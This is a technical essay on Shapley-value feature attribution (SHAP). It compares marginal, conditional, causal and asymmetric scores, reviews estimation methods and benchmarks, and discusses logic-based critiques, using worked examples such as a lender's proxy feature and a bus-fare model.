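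Even then the rankings are imperfect. In one of their tests, with ten features and a non-linear target, the average Spearman coefficient for Shapley importance was between 0.79 and 0.82 for all the boosted trees and pre-trained neural networks they compared. They averaged over correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and used only 200 or 1,000 training rows, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Bank Underground's. They also set all the true coefficients to 1, which leaves some features tied in importance, and they warn that tiny estimation errors can break such ties and lower the Spearman coefficient. A score of 0.8 may therefore make the rankings look worse than they are, but ties are less likely to explain a score of 0.3 or below.

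None of this justifies the common practice of training one model and reading its SHAP chart as a list of causes. Cickovic and Serafino are right about that, whatever scrambled their rankings. Their proposed remedies include reporting scores for groups of related features and examining how predictions change under "what if" variations of the inputs.

### An earlier benchmark with exact Shapley values

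Liu, Khandagale and colleagues used synthetic data to study a different question in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, compares an explanation with the exact conditional Shapley values of the fitted model, so a model that learned the data badly would not count against the explanation.

In the main experiments, they gave five normally distributed features the same correlation with one another, trained models on 1,000 rows and explained 100 more, over ten trials. For each row, they calculated the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a method's scores and the exact ones. These are the averages for a neural network with a feature correlation of 0.5:

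| Method | Correlation with exact conditional scores |
|---|---|
| SHAPR (the similar-rows method of Aas and colleagues) | 0.930 |
| SHAP | 0.810 |
| LIME | 0.711 |
| Random scores | 0.004 |

SHAP lost some accuracy here but still scored 0.81, and at least part of the gap arose because it was estimating marginal scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of score matters and recommend the marginal version for explaining why a model denied a loan.

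The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure used. An older method called breakDown had the worst correlation with the exact scores, −0.127, but ranked first on another of the benchmark's five measures, which checks whether the effects of adding features one at a time follow the order of their scores. BreakDown chooses features greedily by their effect on the output, which suits that test.

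### Corr-SHAP

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of SHAP for correlated features. The method assumes that the features are normally distributed and replaces unknown values with their means given the known ones. It also samples fewer coalitions whose members are highly correlated, then reweights the results to correct for this. Filling in the conditional means replaces the marginal value function with an approximately conditional one, while the change to coalition sampling affects only sampling error.

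They tested it on medical data about diabetes (768 patients, 8 features) and heart disease (303 patients, 13 features), and on two synthetic datasets. For each they trained one XGBoost model and compared the size of the scores with those from Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP:

| Dataset | Median ratio to Kernel SHAP | Median ratio to Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | 1.00 | 0.89 |
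| Synthetic, correlations around 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic, correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

El Hamdi and colleagues conclude that Corr-SHAP is more faithful and more stable than the other methods. But these ratios compare the sizes of scores, and two methods can produce scores of similar typical size and still rank the features differently. Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP normally estimate the same values, so the large difference between their columns needs an explanation. The first synthetic dataset has only ten features, so El Hamdi and colleagues could have computed exact scores and checked which method came closest to them.

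Which method did better on the same dataset depends on the standard used to judge them. The first four features are nearly identical, but the target depends only on the first. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four, while Leverage SHAP gave almost all of it to the first. El Hamdi and colleagues count Corr-SHAP's result as a success and Leverage SHAP's as a failure. The Bank Underground experiment took the true ranking from the formula that generated the target, and by that standard Leverage SHAP's answer would be better.

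## Credit for a feature the model does not use

Suppose a model returns its first feature, so f(x) = x₁, and the data contain a second feature that the model does not use. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For the row (1, 1), the marginal scores are 1 and 0. The conditional scores, from the formula for two correlated features, are 0.55 and 0.45, so the unused feature gets almost half the credit.

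Feature 2 gets 0.45 because its Shapley value averages its contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If it is added first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.9, because the first feature averages 0.9 in rows where the second is 1. If it is added second, the first feature is already known, so the expected output doesn't change. Both pairs of numbers are exact Shapley values.

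Whether the unused feature deserves credit matters most when it is a protected attribute. Say a lender scores applicants by a neighbourhood index, x₁, and leaves their ethnicity, x₂, out of the model. There are two ethnic groups of equal size, coded 1 and −1, and the index is a close proxy for them. The marginal score of 0 is accurate in that ethnicity is not an input to the model, but the average output is 0.9 for one group and −0.9 for the other. A regulator could wrongly take the 0 to mean that the lender treats the groups alike, and a court could wrongly take the conditional score of 0.45 to mean that the lender fed ethnicity into the model.

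A normal SHAP chart would have no bar for ethnicity, because SHAP divides credit only among the model's inputs. To get one, an analyst has to add ethnicity as an input that the model ignores, which requires data on each applicant's ethnicity. If the analyst only wants to know whether outputs differ between the two groups, comparing their average outputs is simpler than computing Shapley values.

### The case for marginal scores

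Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that explaining a model means finding out how its output responds when someone changes its inputs. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers that go into the model. The real features depend on one another, but someone who types a different ethnicity into the model leaves the neighbourhood index as it was. The unknown inputs should therefore keep their overall distribution:

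$$E[f(x)\mid do(x_S=x_S^*)]=E\bigl[f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In causal inference, "do" is the standard notation for a value that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument assumes only one causal fact, that a model's inputs determine its output, so it doesn't require knowing how the real features affect one another.

Lundberg and Lee introduced the independence assumption as a way to approximate the quantity they had defined. If Janzing and colleagues are right, that quantity was the wrong one, and the assumption gives the right one exactly. They therefore warn against trying to "improve" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, and cite the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

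Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional scores because people expect an unused feature to get zero. In one of their examples, the model returns y² and ignores x. The row to explain has x = 5 and y = 5, which is very rare. In all other rows, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The model's output for the rare row is 25, and its average output is about 2.5. Knowing that x is 5 identifies the row just as well as knowing that y is 5, so each feature gets half of the difference, about 11.25.

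They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but the conditional method still gave them non-zero scores. If a lender has to show that its model doesn't use a feature, such scores could make it look as if the model does.

This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, because the dummy property concerns the value function v, not the model. In the opening example, feature 2 is a dummy in the model but not in the conditional game, where it adds 0.9 to the empty coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people care about the model, and that Shapley's properties lose their natural meaning when v also depends on the data.

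Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these add little to the argument. They used linear models, including some fitted to smartphone sensor data, and measured how far each score was from the feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. The marginal scores were much closer, but they were bound to be, because that product is the marginal score of a linear model. The simulations by Aas and colleagues were likewise bound to favor the conditional methods.

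### The case for conditional scores

Aas and colleagues object that marginal scores depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that don't occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) develop this objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The "manifold" is the region where real data lie, which can be much smaller than the space of possible inputs when features depend on one another.

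Their first argument is that marginal scores can differ between two models that agree on all real data. If a person's sex can be worked out from the other inputs, any model that uses it can be rewritten as one that doesn't, with the same output for every real person. The marginal score for sex is then zero in the rewritten model, even though that model treats men and women just as the original did. The conditional scores are the same for both models, because the conditional method only runs a model on realistic rows.

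An exact rewrite is rarely possible, but Frye and colleagues came close with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. A developer could use this weakness of marginal scores to hide a bias.

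Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is correct, since the second network no longer responds to that input. By their definition, a model uses a feature if changing that input changes the output, whereas Frye and colleagues count a feature as used if the model relies on the information it carries, even when that information comes from other inputs.

A second argument is harder to answer in this way. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are close to one of these values and the remaining fifteen are close to the other. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, identified every outlier. Only the first five features of an outlier break the pattern, so a correct explanation should give them the five highest scores.

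With marginal scores, they failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores had a far lower error rate. The marginal method goes wrong because it creates its own outliers. If it keeps seven of the ordinary features and fills in the other thirteen from another row, that row has the opposite value half the time. The result then mixes zeros and ones, and the forest correctly flags it as an outlier. The ordinary features get credit for an anomaly that the filling-in created.

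Frye and colleagues attribute these errors to uncontrolled model behaviour on unrealistic inputs. The forest's behaviour seems reasonable to us, since the mixtures are outliers. This makes the example more worrying, because a marginal explanation can mislead even when the model handles off-distribution points sensibly.

Another problem is that the model may not have learned anything about such points. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, had already documented this for permutation importance. According to its subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model". For example, one can retrain the model without the feature and measure how much accuracy it loses. Conditional scores also need at least one extra model, either of how the features depend on one another or of the original model's output when some features are unknown.

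Frye and colleagues compared conditional scores with scores from retrained models. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 combinations of those ten features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data, but not with its marginal scores. This fits the paper's theoretical result that, for a perfect model, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. Conditional scores for a good model therefore show which features predict the outcome, including features the model could do without.

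### Choosing by purpose

The choice is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy". It also lists Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues among the supporters of the interventional (marginal) approach, although both groups argue for the conditional one.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on what the explanation is for. It recommends marginal scores for a loan applicant who wants to know why the model reached its decision. In the paper's loan example, changing the features identified by marginal scores altered the model's prediction more effectively than changing those identified by conditional scores. It recommends conditional scores for scientific discovery, such as finding out which genes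 affect a disease.

The gene example is the best argument for giving credit to an unused feature. Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, often keeps one of several correlated genes and drops the rest. If it drops the gene that matters, that gene's marginal score is zero. The conditional method still gives the gene some credit, and in the experiment it identified more of the true genes. Marginal scores also identified more of them when the model was an elastic net, a related kind of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. An analyst can therefore handle correlation either when fitting the model or when explaining it.

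Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider marginal scores the best choice for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that these scores take the model out of the context where people use it, which is particularly unhelpful for assessing its effect on real populations. The effect of the lender's model on the two ethnic groups, for example, depends entirely on the correlation that marginal scores ignore.

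Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) give a similar pair of cases in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*. Both use a model that returns its first feature and ignores a correlated second one:

| Setting | Feature the model uses | Feature the model ignores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Earlier offences | Race | Reoffending |
| Hospital | High heart rate | Obesity | Heart attack |

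In court, they would give all the credit to the earlier offences, to show that the model does not use race. In the hospital, they would give obesity some of the credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk. The mathematics is the same in both settings, so no rule based only on the model and the data can produce both results.

It is sensible to choose the version by purpose, but some users have more than one purpose. The same lender may have to explain a decision to an applicant and show a regulator that its model is fair. It would then need to report both versions and label each one.

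### Estimating conditional scores

Computing conditional scores requires estimating v(S) for many coalitions. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe the main ways of doing this in *shapr*, a paper about their R package of the same name, which also has a Python version. Almost all the other packages they list compute only marginal scores. Shapr has no default estimator, so the user must choose one.

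Most of the estimators draw realistic values for the unknown features, run the model on each completed row and average the outputs. They differ in how they find those values:

- **Gaussian.** This method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which needs only their means, variances and covariances. In the opening example, if feature 2 is known to be 1, it draws feature 1 from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and variance 0.19.
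- **Gaussian copula.** This method first converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that an income higher than 90% of all incomes becomes 1.28. It draws the unknown values on that scale and converts them back. Each feature keeps its own distribution, however skewed, and only the dependence has to look normal.
- **Empirical weighting.** This is the similar-rows method from the simulations by Aas and colleagues. It typically keeps just enough of the closest training rows to account for 95% of the total weight.
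- **Conditional inference trees.** For each coalition, the software grows a tree that splits the training rows by their known features, using significance tests to choose the splits. It then draws the unknown values from rows in the same leaf as the input. This works for categories as well as numbers, but ten features require 1,022 sets of splits.
- **Generative neural network.** A variational autoencoder called VAEAC learns to fill in hidden features from visible ones. During training, the software hides different combinations of features, so a single network can handle every coalition.

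If all the features are categories with few levels, shapr can instead count how often each combination occurs and calculate the conditional probabilities directly.

Regression can estimate the conditional v(S) without drawing values, because v(S) is the average output given the known features, and a regression trained on squared error estimates that average. The software runs the original model once on each training row, then fits a second model that predicts those outputs using only the features in S. In the opening example, a regression of f on feature 2 has a slope of 0.9, so it gives v({2}) = 0.9 for the row (1, 1).

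The user can fit a separate regression for each coalition or train a single one for all of them. To train a single one, the user copies each training row once per coalition, blanks out the features outside that coalition and adds markers to show which are missing. With three features, each row becomes six. The number of copies roughly doubles with each extra feature, so when there are many features, the user needs to work with a sample of the copies.

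Estimating each v(S) takes a lot of computation, so it helps to use fewer coalitions. Shapr uses paired sampling and corrects the regression weights for random differences in how often coalitions of the same size are drawn. In tests that Jullum and colleagues cite, Kernel SHAP with these changes was as accurate as the standard version while using 5% to 50% as many coalitions. The package can also use different estimators for different coalition sizes, as the best combined method in those simulations did.

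### Accuracy and cost on real data

True conditional scores aren't available for real data, so researchers need an indirect way to compare the estimators. Frye and colleagues proposed to measure how well the estimated v(S) predicts the model's full output:

$$\text{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{N_S\,N}\sum_{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

Here N is the number of rows explained and N_S is the number of coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. On average, this equals the squared error in v(S) plus a constant that is the same for every estimator. A lower value therefore means a better estimate, but it doesn't show how large the error is, because the constant is unknown.

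We can calculate this measure for the opening example. Knowing feature 1 determines the output. Knowing only feature 2 leaves a variance of 0.19, so even perfect conditional values score (0 + 0.19)/2 = 0.095. The marginal method always predicts 0 when only feature 2 is known, so it scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. It would score worse however precisely it was computed. The measure can therefore rank estimators of conditional scores, but it can't show that conditional scores are the right ones to use.

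Olsen and Christensen used this measure to compare the estimators on five public datasets, evaluating every coalition. These are the results for three of them:

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence assumption | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Linear regression per coalition | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
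| Random forest per coalition | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN per coalition | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 |

The abalone features are body measurements with an average absolute correlation of 0.89, and assuming they are independent gives a very high error score. Every other method in the table cuts that score by at least 80%. For this dataset, using any reasonable estimate of the dependence matters much more than finding the best one.

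The best estimator tends to resemble the model it explains. The diabetes model is linear, and linear regression came within 0.001 of the best score after less than two seconds of computing. The wine model is a random forest, and random forests estimated its conditional values best. Olsen and Christensen recommend matching the estimator to the model in this way, and an earlier comparison also supported it.

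TabPFN suits the regression approach because it doesn't need retraining. It takes the training rows and new rows together and predicts in one pass, so the software only has to delete the unknown columns and supply the model's outputs as the target. On the full abalone data, which also include the animal's sex, it improved on VAEAC by 3.3% and took about four minutes instead of twelve hours. On the Adult income data, with 14 features and 16,384 coalitions, it took three days, compared with 35 days for a tree-based method that was slightly more accurate. These times favor TabPFN somewhat, because it ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

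Olsen and Christensen say that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse, but it did worse than that on the wine data. Its score of 0.129 comes from a version trained partly on real tables. The default version scored about 0.145, the same as the independence assumption and twice the random forest's score. For a model with abrupt steps, such as a random forest, it would be unwise to rely on TabPFN without comparing it with a tree-based estimator.

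One shortcut gives TabPFN the complete table once and treats the unknown features as missing values. It produced some of the worst results, probably because few of the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN had entire columns missing. Adding rows with missing columns to the table helped a great deal, but separate predictions for each coalition were still better overall.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) proposes a pre-trained network that estimates Shapley-type scores without access to the model. This would be useful to people outside the company that owns the model. But the network couldn't distinguish between two models that agree on all real data, so it can't recover marginal scores that depend on off-distribution points.

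Jullum and colleagues recommend trying several estimators and comparing their MSE_v. In simulations, estimators with a low MSE_v also tended to produce accurate Shapley values. But errors in v(S) can cancel out when the software combines coalitions, so an estimator with a slightly lower MSE_v may not give more accurate Shapley values.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Neither value function distinguishes between the possible reasons for a correlation. Obesity might raise a patient's heart rate, or some third condition might cause both. The conditional scores are the same either way, but losing weight would lower the heart rate only in the first case.

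Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, use the model's expected output after intervening in the real world to set the known features to their values. Janzing and colleagues use the same "do" in their formula, but theirs changes only the numbers typed into the model. Here the intervention is on the patient, so setting a feature also changes any other features it causes.

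Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed the same year, keep the conditional value function but allow only orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. Effects then get credit only for what their causes don't already predict. Restricting the orders violates Shapley's symmetry property.

In the opening example, the score of the unused feature 2 depends on what we assume about the cause of the correlation:

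| Assumption | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The causal score is 0.45 only when changing feature 2 would change the output. Obesity gets credit if it raises the heart rate, but none if a hidden condition causes both. The causal score therefore fits the reasoning in the hospital example better than the conditional score does. The asymmetric score in the first row is 0.9 because feature 2 always comes first, so it gets credit for everything it predicts.

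Both methods require causal knowledge. The user must sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, but doesn't have to draw a complete causal diagram. For causal Shapley values, the user must also say which groups contain correlations caused by hidden factors. The software still has to estimate conditional distributions, and for causal Shapley values it often has to draw the unknown values one group at a time.

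Jullum and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from seven features. They assume that the long-term trend comes first, then the season, then the weather, and that hidden factors affect only the two seasonal features. The asymmetric versions use only the 20 of 128 coalitions that fit this order. They often gave the main seasonal feature larger scores than the temperature, whose scores were near zero. The symmetric versions, marginal and conditional, gave the temperature more credit and left the main seasonal feature close to zero.

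Both results are plausible, since the season affects cycling largely by changing the weather. A city might prefer the first if it wants to know why rentals fall in winter, and the second if it wants to know how a warm day in January affects them. The causal order is easy to defend for seasons and weather, but a lender would find it much harder to defend one for income, debt and neighbourhood. If the order is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and the chart won't show the error.

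### Splitting a score in two

Michiels and colleagues suggest keeping the conditional score but showing where it comes from. When feature i joins a coalition S, they split its contribution into two steps, where R denotes the features that are still unknown:

$$\underbrace{E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S]-E[f(X)\mid x_S]}_{\text{model part}}\;+\;\underbrace{E[f(X)\mid x_S,x_i]-E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S]}_{\text{dependence part}}$$

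The first step puts the feature's value into the model without changing what we expect of the remaining features. The second step updates those expectations. Averaging the effect of each step over all orders in which features can be added splits the conditional score into two parts, one from the model's response to the feature and one from what we learn from it about the other features.

For the unused feature in the opening example, the model part is 0 and the dependence part is 0.45. A defendant could see from this that the court's model doesn't use race, but that race still predicts its output.

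The split also helps with the earlier example of a lender whose risk score is twice the credit card balance minus the credit limit. For the applicant who was one standard deviation above average on both, the two methods gave the limit scores with opposite signs:

| Feature | Model part | Dependence part | Conditional score | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1.10 | −0.45 | 0.65 | 2 |
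| Limit | −0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | −1 |

Her high limit lowers the risk score directly, but it also suggests a high balance, which raises the score by more. Either attribution alone would hide one of these effects.

However, the model part is smaller than the marginal score here because, when the other feature is already known, the method compares the applicant with people who share that feature instead of with everyone. In the opening example, the used feature has a model part of 0.55, whereas the marginal method gives it the full point. In the court case, all the credit was supposed to go to the earlier offences, and the model part doesn't do that. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that neither part is a SHAP value by itself, since neither set of parts adds up to the prediction minus the average.

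This method requires no causal knowledge, only a good estimate of the conditional distributions, so it is easier to apply than causal Shapley values. But it can't show whether a patient would benefit from losing weight, because the dependence part for obesity would be the same if obesity and a high heart rate merely had a common cause.

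## A misleading score without any approximation

A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when it alone determines the model's output. This can happen with exact scores, so sampling error isn't the cause. It can also happen when the features are independent, in which case marginal and conditional scores are the same.

### A bus pass that scores zero

Suppose a model predicts bus fares from two yes-or-no features. Feature 1 is whether the passenger has a pass, and feature 2 is whether she travels off-peak. Pass holders pay 1 euro at any time. Everyone else pays 4 euros at peak times and nothing off-peak. Half of all passengers have a pass, half travel off-peak, and the two features are independent. We want to explain the fare of a passenger who has a pass and travels off-peak.

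| Known features | Possible fares | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| Pass | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Off-peak | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the pass comes first, it lowers the expected fare from 1.5 to 1. If it comes second, it raises the expected fare from 0.5 to 1. Each order has a weight of one half, so these changes contribute −0.25 and +0.25, and the pass scores 0. Travelling off-peak lowers the expected fare by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so it scores −0.5.

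A SHAP chart would therefore show no bar for the pass, even though the passenger pays 1 euro because she has a pass and would pay a different fare without it. The chart would also suggest that travelling off-peak saves her half a euro, although she would pay the same at peak times.

The example belongs to a family that Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) describe in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. If pass holders pay a, and everyone else pays b off-peak and c at peak times, the score of the pass is

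$$\phi_1=\frac a2-\frac{3b}8-\frac c8$$

This is zero when a = (3b + c)/4, so for any two different fares b and c, exactly one flat fare a gives the pass a score of zero. An exact zero is therefore a coincidence, but a range of flat fares gives misleadingly small scores. If pass holders paid 1.20 euros instead of 1, the pass would still score only 0.10.

### Features that suffice for an output

Huang and Marques-Silva compare SHAP with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features X is sufficient for the output if fixing those features at their current values guarantees it:

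$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_X=x_X^*\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x^*)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which we can't remove any feature without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the passenger with a pass, the only abductive explanation is the pass, so the time of travel is irrelevant.

We could also look for the minimal sets of features that someone would have to change to get a different output. Earlier work had proved that, taken together, these sets contain exactly the same features as the minimal sets whose values guarantee the current output. An irrelevant feature therefore appears in no set of either kind.

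Huang and Marques-Silva use this definition to test researchers' claims about Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed Shapley explanations before SHAP, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. In the bus example, the time of travel has no influence, in the ordinary sense, on the pass holder's fare, but it has the only non-zero score.

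Their decision trees show how much the scores can depend on other inputs. In two of them, feature 1 is 0 or 1, and features 2 and 3 can each be 0, 1 or 2. Both trees output 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and the input to explain is (1, 2, 2). We add a third tree for comparison:

| Output when feature 1 is 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 8 if feature 3 is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.5 |
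| 3, 4 or 8 if feature 2 is 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three trees have the same logical explanation, which is that the output is 1 because feature 1 is 1. The SHAP scores differ because the trees' outputs differ when feature 1 is 0.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), the preliminary version of an article in Communications of the ACM, gives a simpler tree. It has four binary features and outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and the values of features 2, 3 and 4 are enough to guarantee that. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to this output, but it has the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Its score is positive because learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

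### How common the mismatch is

Several kinds of mismatch appear in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), including irrelevant features with non-zero scores and relevant features with a score of zero. Marques-Silva and Huang then counted them in all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four binary features, with every input equally likely. Each function has 16 inputs and counts as affected if the mismatch occurs for at least one of them. We calculate the shares of inputs from their totals, and most are upper limits because the same input can count more than once:

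| Mismatch | Functions affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | at most 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | at most 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | at most 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.16% |

So the mismatches are much less common among inputs than among functions. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model, so the table doesn't show how often a chart would mislead in practice.

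Huang and Marques-Silva give more realistic evidence from two published decision trees. One diagnoses meningitis from nine features, such as age, vomiting and neck stiffness. For 151 of the tree's 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. The other tree, from a textbook, classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and the same thing happens for 82 of 486 inputs, about 17%.

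They also used five public datasets to build decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin. For these, the rates ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. All these calculations treat every combination of values as equally likely. In practice some combinations are more common than others, so the rates for real cases could be higher or lower.

Some of these examples treat class labels as numbers, even though averaging class 0 and class 4 to get class 2 makes no sense and renumbering the classes would change the scores. In practice, SHAP usually explains a probability or another numerical output. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the result to regression models, whose outputs are numbers. These include models that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as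 the input changes, and models that are differentiable any number of times, so smoothness doesn't prevent the problem. In the paper's two-feature family of models, which includes the bus example, the feature that determines the output always scores zero, while the other feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

### A different question

Defenders of SHAP can reply that these scores correctly explain something else, namely why the passenger's fare differs from the average. She pays 1 euro, which is 0.50 euros less than average, and SHAP divides that difference between her features. Off-peak passengers pay 0.50 euros on average and peak passengers pay 2.50, so it makes sense that her time of travel gets credit.

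The scores for all four kinds of passenger make this clearer:

| Passenger | Fare | Score for pass or no pass | Score for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, off-peak | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pass, peak | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| No pass, off-peak | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| No pass, peak | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

A pass saves a peak passenger 3 euros but costs an off-peak passenger 1 euro. The SHAP scores reflect some of this difference, since the pass gets −1 at peak times and 0 off-peak. The logical explanation is the same for both pass holders, so it can't show that only the peak passenger saves money.

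The meningitis tree is a medical example of this argument. For one patient, age together with either vomiting status or area of residence is enough to guarantee the output. Petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, are irrelevant, but their absence has a score of −0.14, larger in size than the 0.04 that vomiting and area each receive. Yet the tree gives that same output to everyone who has petechiae. Their absence is therefore evidence against the output, and a doctor might reasonably want to see it in the explanation.

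Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. They doubt that any interpretation of the scores would keep these examples from misleading people. This goes too far, because a score can be properly interpreted as a feature's share of the prediction's difference from the average. But they are right that this is much narrower than "importance", and a reader is unlikely to work it out from a bar chart. Someone who wants a different fare needs to know that changing her time of travel won't help.

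They also argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. A counterexample does refute the claim that every score measures a feature's influence on the output, but it doesn't refute Shapley's theorem, which is about how to divide the payoffs of a given game.

### Scores that respect relevance

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. The new one gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features are sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise:

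$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if fixing }S\text{ guarantees the output}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the bus example, a coalition has a value of 1 if it contains the pass and 0 otherwise, so the pass scores 1 and the time of travel scores 0. In the four-feature tree, features 2, 3 and 4 each score a third, and feature 1 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores are a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures a voter's power by how often they turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

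The new scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They add up to 1 instead of the difference between the output and its average. For some logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently, but the new ones are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected.

With numerical outputs, the user also has to decide which differences are too small to matter. Suppose fares that differ by up to 1 euro count as the same. The only possible fares are 0 and 1, so travelling off-peak is enough to guarantee the fare. The pass is enough too, so this tolerance gives each feature a score of one half, even though travelling off-peak is irrelevant to the fare.

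Létoffé and colleagues also propose sSHAP, a method that requires less computation and can use the existing SHAP software. It replaces the model's output with 1 wherever it matches the output being explained and with 0 elsewhere, then computes SHAP scores as usual. In the bus example, this gives the pass a score of 0.5 and the time of travel a score of 0. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP never did.

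However, sSHAP does not always fix the problem. In the earlier four-feature tree, it would only swap the outputs 0 and 1, which reverses the sign of each score. The irrelevant feature would still have the largest absolute score. *The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore implements the stricter scores based on sufficient sets. Like the 2024 paper, it attributes the problem entirely to the value function.

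### Why additive models are easier to explain

In a 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues argued more broadly against using Shapley values to measure feature importance. They argued that fixing the mathematical problems requires further choices, such as assumptions about causes, and that the scores don't suit the purposes for which people want explanations. One of their concerns is that a separate number for each feature poorly describes a model whose features interact.

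Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average 0. For the input (1, 2, 10), the output is 20. The expected output is 0 unless all three features are known, because averaging over any unknown feature makes the product 0. All three features therefore get the same score, 20/3, even though their values differ.

An additive model avoids this because it is a sum of functions of one feature each:

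$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_M(x_M)$$

As in a linear model, feature j's marginal contribution is the same in every order:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j^*)-E[f_j(x_j)]$$

The contributions can't cancel out as they did for the bus pass. The bus model isn't additive, because traveling at peak time instead of off-peak costs 4 euros more without a pass and nothing extra with one.

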